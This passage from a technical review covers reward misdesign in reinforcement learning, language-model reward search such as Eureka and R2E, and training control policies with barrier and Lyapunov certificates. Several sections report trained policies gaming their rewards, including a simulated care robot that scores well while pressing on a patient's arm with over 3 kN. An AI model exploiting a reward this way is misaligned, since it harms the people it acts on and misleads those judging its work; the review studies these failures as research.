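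The invalid rewards arose mainly because people judged each state separately, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. In the interviews, 83% of participants reasoned by ranking states. One ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, worth 1 point, and being both as worst, worth -1. Being only hungry was worth 0.3 points, and being only thirsty was worth -0.35.

The rewards seem sensible for each state, but their totals favour the wrong policy. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. The creature earns 0.3 points a step on the way to the food. If it arrives before getting thirsty, it eats for nine steps on average at 1 point each, loses 0.35 when it gets thirsty, and then loses 1 point a step on the way back. With a drink at the end, the whole trip takes 29 steps and earns less than 3 points, while standing at the water and drinking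 for 29 steps earns up to 8.7. More than half of all trips fail because the creature gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this didn't always help. One explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the creature at the water, yet their own reward gave 0.5 points for this state and failed when the food and water were far apart.

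The percentages from this study don't carry over to vehicles. A real driving reward has more terms, which could raise the error rate, but a team may work on it for months and review it carefully, which could lower it. The study shows that people with relevant training make these mistakes even when the reward has only four numbers and a correct reward is available from the start. For a car, nobody can compute the optimal policy exactly, so it is harder to tell whether bad driving comes from the reward or the training. There is also no agreed task metric to compare against.

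### Eight checks on published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the rewards in 19 publications. They studied ten in depth, and for nine they had to ask the original researchers for details missing from the paper. They propose eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

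| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a style of driving, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 fail |
| Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 fail |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 fail |
| Loopholes | Trained policies exploit the reward | One subtle case, no blatant ones |
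| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as comfort | 10 of 10 fail |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward by watching trained policies | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, uses a reward of 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, and 2 points for leaving the lane completely. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway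 therefore earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501 points, while the parked car earns nothing.

A reward that Isele and colleagues used for turning at intersections passes this check. The car loses 0.01 points per 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. A successful four-second turn scores 0.8, a crash halfway through scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1.

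The risk-tolerance check asks what probability of success p makes driving and waiting score the same:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The break-even success rate is about 0.835, or roughly five successful turns per collision. A turn is about 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving over waiting if the car travels more than 0.11 km per collision. Moving the break-even point to one collision per 2,000 km would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

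The strictest of the nine rewards has a break-even point of about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These figures depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, but the gaps are too large for those assumptions to matter much. A better defence is that the researchers trained these policies in simulation, where a heavier penalty might have left an inexperienced policy standing still, as in the two-route example. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that the reward should still reflect the real risk tolerance, and that any lower penalty should be only a temporary aid early in training.

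*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a later survey, describes similar problems. Many of the rewards it covers apply the same penalty to a low-speed bump as to hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and the rewards in nine publications have no term for comfort.

Designers can measure how well a reward matches people's preferences before training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a follow-up to the Hungry Thirsty study, introduces the trajectory alignment coefficient for this purpose. People say which of two recorded trajectories they prefer, and the coefficient compares their answers with the total reward each trajectory earns. It is 1 if the two always agree and −1 if they never do. In the paper's 11-person study on Hungry Thirsty, access to the coefficient raised participants' success rate by 41% when picking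 rewards that train good policies. The coefficient can expose mistakes such as a reward that favors drinking forever, but only if someone includes a trajectory that shows this behavior.

### Evolving a cost function

Trial and error is a kind of search, so a computer can do it. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) automates this search for constrained reinforcement learning, in which a separate cost function measures unsafe behaviour and the algorithm is designed to keep the expected total cost below a limit. Two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, still produced violations when the limit was zero.

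He et al. first tried to fix this by hand, adding a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard. With this change, PPO-Lagrangian committed almost no violations and still did its task well. CPO also stopped committing violations, but did its task much worse. A cost function, like a reward, can therefore suit one algorithm and not another.

AutoCost instead evolves an extra cost, computed by a neural network with 41 parameters. It starts with 50 random networks and, for each one, trains a policy with each of the two algorithms, which makes the result less likely to suit only one of them. It keeps the 10% of networks with the fewest measured violations and randomly changes them to produce the next 50. Once more than 10% of the networks lead to no violations, it chooses among those by task reward. The search took 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards.

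With the best network, both algorithms had no measured violations on the original task, on three variants with other goals and obstacles, or with a car-like robot. On a four-legged robot, CPO learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. The safer policies also received less task reward.

The evolved network mostly penalizes the robot for being close to a hazard, so it works like the proximity term in Hao's robot-arm experiments. A wide safety margin set by hand also eliminated violations, but it reduced task reward much more than the network did.

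### Language models that write rewards

AutoCost can change only the parameters of a fixed network. Language models can rewrite the whole reward as computer code, adding or removing terms as well as changing weights. The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4. Given a task description and the simulator's source code, GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards. Eureka trains a policy with each one and scores the policy with a fitness function, a task metric supplied by a person. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward, along with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and prompts it for 16 new versions.

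Eureka repeats this for five rounds and restarts the whole search five times, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka was at a disadvantage because earlier work had tuned the PPO settings for the human rewards. But it also had an advantage, since it could select its reward using the same metric that decided the comparison.

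Later systems mostly change how the search proceeds. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs and combining good rewards. It keeps a pool of the five best rewards, so a bad round can't erase earlier progress. On a scale where a sparse reward scores 0 and the human-designed reward scores 1, R2E averaged 2.49 across six tasks, compared with 1.46 for Eureka and 1.85 and 2.15 for two newer systems, REvolve and RF-Agent.

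Training more candidates raised success on a two-handed pen task from 39% with 16 candidates to 90% with 80 and 95% with 120. But an engineer who automates the choice of reward weights may have to tune the search's own parameters instead. For example, expanding the pool from 5 rewards to 16 reduced success on the same task from 90% to 56%.

The same trade-offs appear when a language model revises a driving reward. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes using GPT-5.2 to improve a reward for steering through curves in CARLA. The first revision improved some steering measures but reduced the car's overall progress, so the reward needed further adjustment. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, begins with a simplified version of an existing reward and gives a language model several metrics to balance.

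### Searching without a task metric

All of these searches need someone to define success numerically, which can be as hard as writing the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in a realistic racing game. Their instructions were simply to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained policies with five of them. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, then compared pairs of policies using video and driving data. A person watched the winner and gave written feedback.

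In all ten runs of the whole search, the final policy kept its collisions and time off the track within limits based on the record of GT Sophy, a superhuman racing policy whose reward experts had refined over a long period. Three of the ten policies finished in better positions than GT Sophy on average. When a language model replaced the person giving feedback, only three of ten policies stayed within the limits.

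The vision-language model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the humans agreed with one another. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video. Its comparisons were fairly good, but human feedback still made a large difference to collisions and rule-breaking.

In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) withhold even the task description. A language model proposes rewards based on what the policy can observe and do, and a vision-language model ranks the resulting behaviour in a tournament. They designed the method for exploration, where nobody knows in advance what the environment contains. They point out that the same behaviour can fit several objectives, which makes the method a poor match for a controller with definite safety requirements.

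The number of training runs varies widely between these methods, and so does what a person still has to provide.

| Method | What ranks the candidates | Training runs per search | What a person still specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCost (He and colleagues) | Measured violations, then task reward | 100 per generation | Definition of a violation, task reward, sensor inputs, network size, mutation rules |
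| Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues) | Fitness function | 400 | Task description, simulator code, fitness function, PPO settings |
| R2E (Chang and colleagues) | Task metric | 80 | The same, plus pool size and the schedule of roles |
| Gran Turismo (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues) | Vision-language model's preferences | 20, plus final training | Task description, annotated list of states and actions, feedback after each round |
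| WATERFALL (Triantafyllidis and colleagues) | Vision-language model's tournament | 50 or 100 | States and actions available to the policy, prompts, training schedule |

Twenty runs can still take a lot of computing. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one data-centre graphics card and a dozen PlayStations. The search shortens each run to a fifth of that, so twenty runs take about 40 days of machine time, although runs within a round can proceed in parallel.

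### High scores and harmful behaviour

Each of these papers reports that its method beats earlier ones, usually on different tasks and with different budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods under matched conditions. REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. The study also tested 30 individual design choices, such as how much of the search history to show the language model, and only four clearly helped. It did not include R2E, so it is unclear whether R2E's lead would hold under matched conditions.

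Extra rounds of revision also brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The language model often tunes weights as an engineer would, but with many more attempts.

In a small follow-up, two of the study's researchers watched the trained policies. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

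Two raters are too few to measure how common such behaviour is, but the force was measured in the simulator and doesn't depend on their opinion. A vision-language model would probably have missed it too, because contact force is hard to see on video. An automated search can't correct for a harm that its metric or judge doesn't detect, and a stronger search may find more ways to score well while causing that harm.

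All of these methods judge a policy by running it, which does not prove that it is safe. A test with no violations only puts an upper bound on the likely violation rate. If a policy completes 1,000 independent episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. It is also too optimistic if the same episodes were used to select the policy from many candidates, since some candidates do well by luck.

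He and colleagues point out that a plot of their evolved cost around a hazard resembles a learned barrier function. They see it as an advantage that AutoCost doesn't require anyone to mark out safe and unsafe regions in advance. But it doesn't train the cost to satisfy the barrier conditions or check whether it does.

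## Training a policy and its certificate with one loss function

Certificate learning, unlike AutoCost, trains directly on the certificate's inequalities. The algorithm adds up how much the current policy and certificate violate each inequality, then adjusts both to reduce the total. It needs a model of the dynamics but no reward function.

### A barrier function worked out by hand

Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. The policy chooses a deceleration u, which the brakes limit to a. The dynamics are d' = −v and v' = −u. Since the cart needs at least v²/(2a) metres to stop, a natural barrier function is the stopping distance minus the distance available:

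B = v²/(2a) − d

With a = 2 and d = 10, a speed of 6 gives B = 9 − 10 = −1, so the cart can stop one metre before the wall. A speed of 7 gives B = 12.25 − 10 = 2.25, so the cart will hit the wall whatever the policy does. B can therefore be positive before a crash happens. For a cart moving towards the wall, the states with B ≤ 0 are exactly the viability kernel.

The rate of change of B is

B' = v · v'/a − d' = v(1 − u/a)

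Full braking keeps B constant, and anything less makes it rise. The barrier condition B' ≤ −κB allows B to rise while it is negative, so full braking always satisfies the condition on the safe set. Solving for u gives the least braking that satisfies it, u ≥ a(1 + κB/v). At 6 m/s with κ = 0.1, that is 1.97 m/s² at 10 metres from the wall and 1.3 m/s² at 30 metres. The cart can coast until it is 69 metres away, or 15 metres with κ = 1, so a larger κ lets it start braking later.

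Outside the safe set, the condition requires B to fall, but full braking can only hold it constant, so no policy can satisfy the condition there with this B. This affects methods that impose the condition at every state in the region, including Jin and colleagues'. Safety depends only on what happens at the boundary, where B = 0, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) imposes the condition only there. The boundary moves whenever B changes, so the algorithm has to locate it again in every training iteration.

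### From inequalities to penalties

For most systems nobody can write down B this easily, so a neural network has to represent it. A second network represents the policy. The algorithm draws random states from the starting set, the unsafe set and the whole region, and turns each inequality into a penalty using the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The penalty is zero where the inequality holds and equals the size of the violation where it doesn't. For a barrier function, the certificate loss is the sum of three averages:

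- w₁ × the average of ReLU(B(x)) over sampled starting states
- w₂ × the average of ReLU(ε − B(x)) over sampled unsafe states
- w₃ × the average of ReLU(∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) + κB(x)) over samples from the whole region

The loss includes a small margin ε because B must be strictly positive on unsafe states. The survey by Dawson and colleagues describes the same form of loss for any certificate, a weighted sum with one clipped average for each condition.

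The policy π appears only in the third term, but one gradient step changes both the policy and the certificate. In a simplified example, each network is replaced with a single number, so that the certificate is B = cv² − d and the policy is u = kv. Suppose c starts at 0.25, the correct value for these brakes, with k = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, and the only sample is at d = 10 and v = 6. The policy brakes at 1.2 m/s², so B rises at 2.4 per second. The limit is 0.1, so the penalty is 2.3. Its derivative is −18 with respect to k and −10.8 with respect to c. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.005 therefore raises k to 0.29 and c to 0.304.

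The cart now brakes at 1.74 m/s², and the penalty at this sample is zero. But B at this state has risen from −1 to 0.94, so the certificate no longer classifies the state as safe. If the state belongs to the starting set, the first term gives a penalty of 0.94, which pushes c back down. Harder braking is then the way to reduce both penalties. The choice of starting set therefore affects the policy even though the policy doesn't appear in the first term.

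Standard neural-network software computes these derivatives automatically, including the gradient ∇B inside the third term. Because the loss contains that gradient, the certificate network needs a smooth activation function such as tanh. The loss itself can still use ReLU because training does not require the ReLU's derivative with respect to the state.

This loss is a much more direct training signal than a reward. Each sample is a single state, and the algorithm uses the model to compute the size of the violation at that state. It doesn't need to run the system, work out which earlier action caused a crash, or discount future rewards.

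Changing a reward weight can change which policy is optimal. The loss weights don't have this effect if some policy and certificate satisfy every inequality, because any such pair has zero loss for all positive weights. The weights can still affect how easily training finds such a pair. When zero loss is unreachable, as it is for the cart outside its safe set, they also determine which violations remain.

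The designer must specify which states are unsafe and where the system may start, but no longer has to decide how many metres of progress are worth one collision.

### Jin and colleagues' method

Jin and colleagues train a policy with two certificates, a barrier function B for safety and a Lyapunov-like function V for reaching the goal. A classical Lyapunov function proves convergence to a single point. Theirs allows a goal set, and has to satisfy two conditions:

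- V(x) ≤ 0 at one or more states, all of them inside the goal set
- ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −β(V(x)) everywhere, where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0

The experiments use β(V) = V, and κ = 1 in the barrier condition. V is positive outside the goal set, so it must shrink at least exponentially there, and the system approaches the states where V is zero or less.

Their ideal loss penalizes the worst violation of each inequality over all states. Finding the worst violation of a neural network is a hard optimization problem, so they use averages over 500 random states from each set instead. They also define V as a sum of squares of a network's outputs, so it can't be negative. Its loss then needs only two terms, which penalize V for being above zero on the goal set and for not falling fast enough. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the barrier loss and the Lyapunov-like loss, and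 gradient descent minimizes it over all three networks.

The certificate networks have two hidden layers, each with eight times as many units as the system has states. In all four experiments, the policy is a much simpler linear function, u = Kx, with two adjustable numbers for the pendulum and twelve for the drone.

| Test | States | Starting set | Unsafe set | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | ‖x‖ ≤ 2 | 2.5 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 3 | Origin |
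| Cart-pole | 4 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.8 | 0.9 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 1.3 | Origin |
| Vehicle path tracking | 2 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 0.8 | Disc of radius 0.2 |
| Planar drone | 6 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5 | 0.9 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 1 | Origin |

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the state vector, which combines positions, angles and speeds. In every test the unsafe set is a shell around the starting set, so a policy is safe if it keeps the state from moving too far from the starting set. None of the tests has an obstacle to steer around.

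For the pendulum and the cart-pole (a pole hinged to a moving cart), Jin and colleagues also trained a policy without the barrier function. The pendulum passed through the unsafe shell before reaching its goal, and four of the five cart-pole trajectories crossed the unsafe region. With the barrier function, none of the plotted trajectories for either system entered the unsafe region. The cart-pole started from the same states in both cases. They trained the vehicle and the drone only with both certificates, and these systems also avoided the unsafe region in every plotted run.

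Adding the barrier function to training changed the pendulum policy's torque from u = −0.33α − 0.60α' to u = 2.01α − 2.13α', where α is the angle. The new policy resists speed more than three times as strongly. It also pushes the pendulum away from the goal in proportion to the angle, which partly cancels gravity and makes the pendulum fall more slowly.

These tests are fairly easy. In the equations for the pendulum and the cart-pole, gravity pulls towards the goal, so the task is to bring a hanging pendulum to rest rather than balance an upright one. Jin and colleagues also don't compare their method with any other, so the experiments can't show how it performs against a policy trained on a reward.

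In a numerical solution of the published pendulum equations with the published policy, a pendulum released at rest from 2 radians, on the edge of the permitted set, also briefly enters the unsafe shell, with ‖x‖ peaking at about 2.55. If Jin and colleagues used the printed numbers, no valid barrier function exists for this policy, and their check after training did not detect this.

We can also show without simulation that no function B meets all the certificate conditions for this policy. At about 2.59 radians, the policy's torque exactly balances gravity, so a pendulum at rest there stays at rest. B therefore doesn't change, and the third condition reduces to 0 ≤ −B, or B ≤ 0. But that state is inside the unsafe shell, where B must be positive.

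### Losses that reach zero too easily

The sampled loss that Jin and colleagues print averages the values before applying the ReLU, the reverse of the order above, so states that satisfy an inequality by a wide margin can cancel out states that violate it. Suppose that 100 of 500 samples violate an inequality by 1 and the other 400 satisfy it by a margin of 1. The average is −0.6, so the printed loss is zero. Applying the ReLU to each sample before averaging gives a loss of 0.2, and the 100 violations still contribute to the gradient.

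The printed term for unsafe states also lacks the minus sign and the margin ε that appear in the ideal loss. It therefore penalizes B for being positive on unsafe states, which is the opposite of what the barrier condition requires. A constant B = −1 would make the whole barrier loss zero for any policy. The printed term is probably a misprint, since the ideal loss has the right sign.

Averaging in the right order doesn't fix a deeper flaw in the Lyapunov-like loss, which is zero for any policy if V is zero everywhere. Such a V is zero on the goal set, as required, and never has to decrease. But it proves nothing, because the states where V ≤ 0 are supposed to lie inside the goal set, and here they include every state. Even the ideal loss allows this solution, because it has no margin forcing V to be positive outside the goal set. Training can also reduce the loss without changing the policy,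 since dividing V by 100 divides the loss by 100.

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, build positivity into the network. Their certificate is V(x) = ‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G keeps any two outputs at least μ times as far apart as their inputs, for a fixed μ > 0. V is therefore at least μ²‖x‖² everywhere, whatever the network's parameters. Only the decrease condition is left to learn, and a single loss term trains both the certificate and the policy. That term depends on the direction of V's gradient but not its length, so scaling V down doesn't reduce the loss. Pauli and Barreau demonstrate the method on two systems with two state variables each. The decrease condition must still be verified after training.

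### Neural Lyapunov Control

Researchers have proposed neural networks as Lyapunov functions since the 1990s, but early demonstrations were limited to small systems. According to Dawson and colleagues' survey, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) introduced the first method to train a policy and a Lyapunov function together. Jin and colleagues build on this method by adding a barrier function and a goal set.

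The loss, which Chang and colleagues call the Lyapunov risk, is

average of [ReLU(−V(x)) + ReLU(∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)))] + V(0)²

The loss clips each sample before averaging. Its terms penalize a negative V, a V that rises, and a V that isn't zero at the goal. V = 0 everywhere also makes this loss zero, but a second component of the algorithm, called the falsifier, rejects that solution. As in simulation-guided synthesis, the falsifier looks for counterexamples, here states where V is not positive or not falling, and adds them to the training samples. It searches the whole region except a small ball around the goal, and the process ends when it proves that no counterexamples exist there.

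The policy starts from a linear controller that engineers compute with a standard method, and in practice it almost always stays linear. The certificate can start from random values.

On an inverted pendulum, the method found a function that satisfies the conditions everywhere within a distance of 6 from the upright position. The guaranteed region of attraction is the largest level set that fits inside that ball. Sum-of-squares optimisation certified an ellipse 1.75 by 1.2. Chang and colleagues report that, across their examples, the region of attraction was 300% to 600% larger than with the standard linear controller.

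Training time rose quickly with the difficulty of the system. The pendulum took 430 iterations on 500 samples. Balancing a two-link robot with four states took 4,000 iterations on 1,000 samples and about 235 times as long as the pendulum. A landing aircraft with six states took only about 57 times as long as the pendulum, so training time depends on more than the number of states.

Besides training for a valid certificate, Chang and colleagues try to enlarge the region of attraction by adding the average of ‖x‖ − αV(x) to the loss, where α is tunable. They want V to grow at a suitable rate with distance from the goal, and they find that the term greatly affects the resulting policy. Since ‖x‖ doesn't depend on the networks, the term as printed only favours larger values of V.

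Adding an objective to the loss brings back the kind of trade-off that reward weights create. Satisfying the inequalities is no longer enough to minimize the loss, and if α is large enough, violating them can lower it. The survey warns that any added objective can cause this problem. A poorly chosen α can stop the algorithm from finding a solution, but the falsifier prevents it from accepting an invalid certificate.

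### One function for safety and stability

A Lyapunov function and a separate barrier function can demand incompatible inputs at the same state. One response is to make progress a soft constraint, which can lead to the deadlock described earlier. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, instead use one function V for both properties, with a threshold c:

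- V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else
- V ≤ c on the safe set, and V > c on the unsafe set
- At every state except the goal, some input u makes V fall at a rate of at least λV

If the controller always picks such an input, V is a Lyapunov function and V − c is a barrier function, so the system converges to the goal without becoming unsafe.

The third condition says only that a suitable input exists. This leaves the controller free to choose among the suitable inputs at run time, by solving a small quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

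minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to ∇V · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −λV

Here the dynamics have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, so the constraint is linear in u. The nominal input can come from any controller, even an unsafe one. If that input satisfies the constraint, the programme returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns the closest input that does.

In the braking cart example, the constraint is the cart's barrier condition. With κ = 0.1, a cart 30 metres from the wall at 6 m/s must brake at 1.3 m/s² or more. The programme therefore raises a driver's request for 0.5 m/s² to 1.3 m/s², but leaves a request for 1.5 m/s² unchanged. At 70 metres, the driver can choose any braking rate the brakes can deliver.

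Dawson, Qin and colleagues also want the guarantee to hold when a physical quantity is uncertain, such as a drone's payload. They include one constraint for each extreme value and require a single input to satisfy all of them. For the drone, the constraint is linear in the reciprocal of the mass, so an input that satisfies it for both the lightest and the heaviest load also satisfies it for every load in between.

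Training uses a second network, the proof controller, whose main purpose is to show that a suitable input exists. The loss penalizes V at the goal, values of V on the wrong side of c at safe and unsafe samples, and insufficient decrease in V under the proof controller. For each sample, the algorithm also solves the quadratic programme and multiplies the decrease penalty by how far the constraints must be relaxed. The decrease penalty is therefore zero wherever the programme has a solution, even if the proof controller hasn't found it yet. Another term, with a weight of 0.00001, keeps the proof controller close to the nominal one. At run time, the quadratic programme uses V without the proof controller.

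They compared the result with robust model predictive control, which makes a new plan at each time step, looking several steps ahead and allowing for disturbances. The table shows five of their seven simulated tasks, with the planner updating every 0.1 seconds.

| Task | Safe trials, learned V | Safe trials, predictive control | Time per step, learned V | Time per step, predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
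| Drone hovering, 9 states | 100% | 100% | 9.7 ms | 316 ms |
| Drone near the ground, 6 states | 100% | 100% | 13.1 ms | 247 ms |
| Segway ducking under an obstacle | 100% | 21% | 4.4 ms | 215 ms |
| Satellite rendezvous | 100% | 39% | 8.2 ms | 187 ms |
| Drone among obstacles, 6 states | 83% | 53% | 18.6 ms | 277 ms |

In the last row, a trial counts only if the drone also reaches the goal.

The learned controller is faster because V summarizes the long-term consequences of each input, so the controller only has to look one step ahead. In one of the car-tracking tasks, its quadratic programme had 2 variables and 2 constraints, while the planner's had 35 variables and 23 constraints. The planner needed more than 0.1 seconds per step in all five tasks, so it could only achieve these results in a simulation that ran slower than real time. With updates every 0.25 seconds, the planner's success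 rate among the obstacles fell to zero.

The safety comparison is less convincing than the speed comparison. The planner couldn't easily represent the irregular safe regions in the last three tasks, so it had to follow a safe path prepared in advance, and it failed to stay on that path with the Segway and the satellite. A planner that handled these regions directly might have done better. The planner also used a linear approximation of each system. Where that approximation was good, the planner could be more accurate than the learned controller. Its average error on the hovering drone was 0.10, compared with 0.46 for the learned controller.

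The guarantee also requires the quadratic programme to have a solution. In most of the tasks, Dawson, Qin and colleagues let the programme relax its constraints for a large penalty, so that the controller always returns some input. The proof of safety doesn't apply when the constraints are relaxed.

### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to a fixed goal, but a drone or a car often has to follow a moving reference. The certificate for this task is a contraction metric, a matrix M(x) that defines a squared distance δᵀM(x)δ between two nearby trajectories separated by δ. If this distance shrinks exponentially for every pair of nearby trajectories, all trajectories converge, including the reference trajectory itself. The condition is

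M' + M(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀM + 2λM ≺ 0

where ≺ 0 means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. A + BK describes how the closed-loop system changes a small displacement. B here is the matrix through which the inputs act and K is the derivative of the policy. The number λ sets the rate of convergence.

In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) train the policy and the metric together. Each sample is a randomly drawn state, reference state and reference input, so training doesn't require running the system. The algorithm penalizes a matrix that isn't negative definite by testing it along random directions and counting the violations. Minimizing this penalty alone gave poor results, so they added two conditions from the theory that constrain only the metric.

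Sun and colleagues compared the certificate method with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Eureka also uses, on four systems. Both used the same policy network. PPO's reward was 1/(1 + tracking error), with a preset weight on each component of the error. The score adds up the error over time, so lower is better. The certificate method scored 0.66 against PPO's 0.74 on a planar aircraft and 0.59 against 0.79 on a drone near the ground. The gap was much larger on a nine-state drone (0.77 against 1.42) and a Segway (0.70 against 1.41). They say they did their best to tune PPO for the Segway.

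This comparison holds the policy network fixed, but the certificate method uses exact equations for the dynamics, while PPO has to learn from simulated experience. Some of the certificate method's advantage probably comes from that extra information rather than from the training signal. The experiment also doesn't show how much a better reward would have helped PPO.

### Why zero loss on samples is not a proof

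A certificate has to satisfy its inequalities at every state in the region, but the loss is computed at only some of those states. In the example with one gradient step, the updated cart policy satisfies the decrease condition at the single training sample. However, when the same cart is half a metre from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the certificate gives B = −0.2, which marks the state as safe. The policy brakes in proportion to speed, so its braking weakens as the cart slows, and the cart needs about 3.4 metres to stop. It hits the wall, although the brakes could have stopped it in 25 centimetres.

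More samples make such gaps smaller, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Spread evenly over two dimensions, 500 points give about 22 per axis. Over six dimensions, as in Jin and colleagues' drone test, they give fewer than three.

Violations can also be small and scattered. For the nine-state drone, Dawson, Qin and colleagues checked a fine grid that varied only two of the states, and found that the decrease condition was violated by at most 0.00019. They argue from a theory of "almost Lyapunov functions" that such small, sparse violations may cause only a temporary overshoot. That is plausible, but the theory requires bounds on the violations across the whole region, and checking a two-dimensional slice can't provide them. They accept that good performance in simulation doesn't replace rigorous verification.

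Another approach is to change the loss so that reaching zero proves the inequalities hold throughout the region. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) divides the region into cells and, for each inequality, computes a bound that holds throughout each cell. For example, in the cart's cell with speeds from 5 to 6 and distances from 10 to 11, B = v²/4 − d is at most 6²/4 − 10 = −1, so B is negative throughout the cell. The loss penalizes these bounds instead of values at sampled points. The bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can still train the policy and certificate together, and the algorithm splits cells where the bounds are too loose.

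Kong and colleagues apply joint training to systems with random disturbances, where the certificate proves a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely. In all four of their joint training tasks, they obtained a policy with a proven probability of at least 95%. They also tested certificates trained only on samples and, in every case study, found at least one state in a large random sample that violated a certificate condition.

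Other recent methods provide the same kind of guarantee. Set-based training computes with sets of states instead of individual states. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses networks whose output is monotone in their inputs, and proves that zero loss makes the certificate valid. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a policy and a contraction metric with interval bounds, but doesn't yet guarantee that the system stays in the region where the proof holds.

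Covering the whole region with cells takes a lot of computing time. Kong and colleagues needed about 5 minutes to train a policy and certificate for a pendulum with two states, but about 23 hours for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three. Certifying a five-state system with no policy to train took about 32 hours and 342,000 cells, which was roughly the method's practical limit.

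## Choices that decide whether certificate training succeeds

Gradient descent on a certificate loss often fails when the policy and the certificate both start from random weights, even if a valid pair exists. Researchers work around this by choosing which policy to start from, which states to train on, how large a region to cover and what kind of network to use for the certificate, all of which the loss function does not specify. Some of these choices save the designer a search, but others only replace one tuned parameter with another.

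### Why random starts fail

The problem appears even in a system with one state, x' = x + u, which drifts away from the goal at x = 0 unless the policy counteracts the drift. Under the policy u = −kx, the state grows at a rate of s = 1 − k, so the policy is stabilizing only if k > 1. The certificate V = px² then changes at a rate of 2psx², so the loss at a single sample x = 1 is 2ps.

Gradient descent can lower this loss by reducing s, which improves the policy, or by reducing p, which only flattens the certificate. It does both at once, and for small steps p² − s² stays constant. If k starts at 0 and p at 2, s reaches zero while p is still 1.73, and a small margin in the loss would then make the policy stable. If p starts at 0.5 instead, p reaches zero first. The loss is then zero and V is zero everywhere, but the state still grows at a rate of 0.87. Whether training stabilizes the system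 therefore depends on the initial scale of V, which is unrelated to the task.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) report that jointly training the policy and certificate networks from random weights often fails to converge. They attribute this to the policy, because a network with random weights is highly nonlinear and can make the closed-loop system unstable. An unstable system has no Lyapunov function, so the certificate network has no valid function to learn until the policy improves.

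### Starting from a linear controller

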